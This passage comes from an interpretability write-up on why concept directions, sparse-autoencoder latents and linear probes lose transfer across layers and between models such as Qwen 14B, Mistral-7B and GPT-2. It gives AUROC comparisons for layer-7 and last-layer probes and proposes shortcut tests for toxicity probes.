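After five layers this is 3.4, compared with 5 for independent additions. If concept directions behaved the same way, their similarity would drop quickly over one layer and more slowly after that. Gangloff's measurements don't show this pattern, since the cosines four layers apart were no higher overall than the geometric prediction. This may be because averaging over many texts removes most of the temporary content.

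Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, after gathering more context, removes those that don't fit. For the number 1,808,202, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the final "202", and the next layer might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this hypothesis. If it is right, an SAE trained at one layer will have some latents for content that the next layer removes, and no change of basis could make those latents transfer.

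Cancellation also depends on the token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 pairs of adjacent layers showed cancellation at a line break, compared with 7.6 at the word "sustainability". The averages were also high for numbers and punctuation. Gangloff read the last token of each text, and most of the risk-taking directions came from the last token of a prompt. Such tokens are often punctuation or formatting, so drift may be slower on ordinary words. Slower drift on those words could help explain why the direction averaged over whole responses was so stable.

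GPT-2 showed no cancellation of this kind. The sudden failure of the layer-8 SAE at layer 10 of GPT-2 small therefore needs another explanation.

### When a fitted map doesn't restore transfer

A map between layers can correct a shared rotation, but early probes sometimes still fail at late layers, as the layer-7 probes in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* did when moved to other models. With the same method, probes from the original model's last layer had much higher average AUROC scores across five safety-related concepts.

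| Layer of the original probe | Qwen 14B, layer 24 | Qwen 14B, layer 48 (last) | Mistral-7B, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.59 to 0.63 |
| 28 (last) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 to 0.93 |

The low score of 0.63 must come from the map or from what the layer-7 probes detect. Information about the concepts is still present at layer 48, because the layer-28 probes detect them well there. Bad layer-7 probes can't be the only cause, because the same probes scored 0.87 at layer 24.

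The map works backwards, using the new model's activations to predict the quantities that the original probes read. If a layer-7 probe detects offensive words, for example, the map has to recover information about those words. By the last layer, the model may have replaced much of that detail with information about the next token. No linear map could then recover what the early probe reads, although a probe trained at the last layer could still detect toxicity from other evidence.

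Alternatively, the relation between the layers may not be linear. The paper proves, under standard assumptions, that if two models always give the same outputs, their final activations differ only by a linear map and a constant. It doesn't prove this for earlier layers. The strong results for probes from the last layer fit this theory, although real models satisfy its assumptions only approximately.

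Both possibilities would look like a change specific to the concept in the table of causes, because in each case the map fails and a native probe works. Researchers can check whether the early probe detects something else by testing it at its own layer on examples where the likely shortcut and the property disagree. Negated statements served this purpose for truth probes. For toxicity, the examples could be harmless sentences that quote offensive words and hostile sentences that contain no offensive words.
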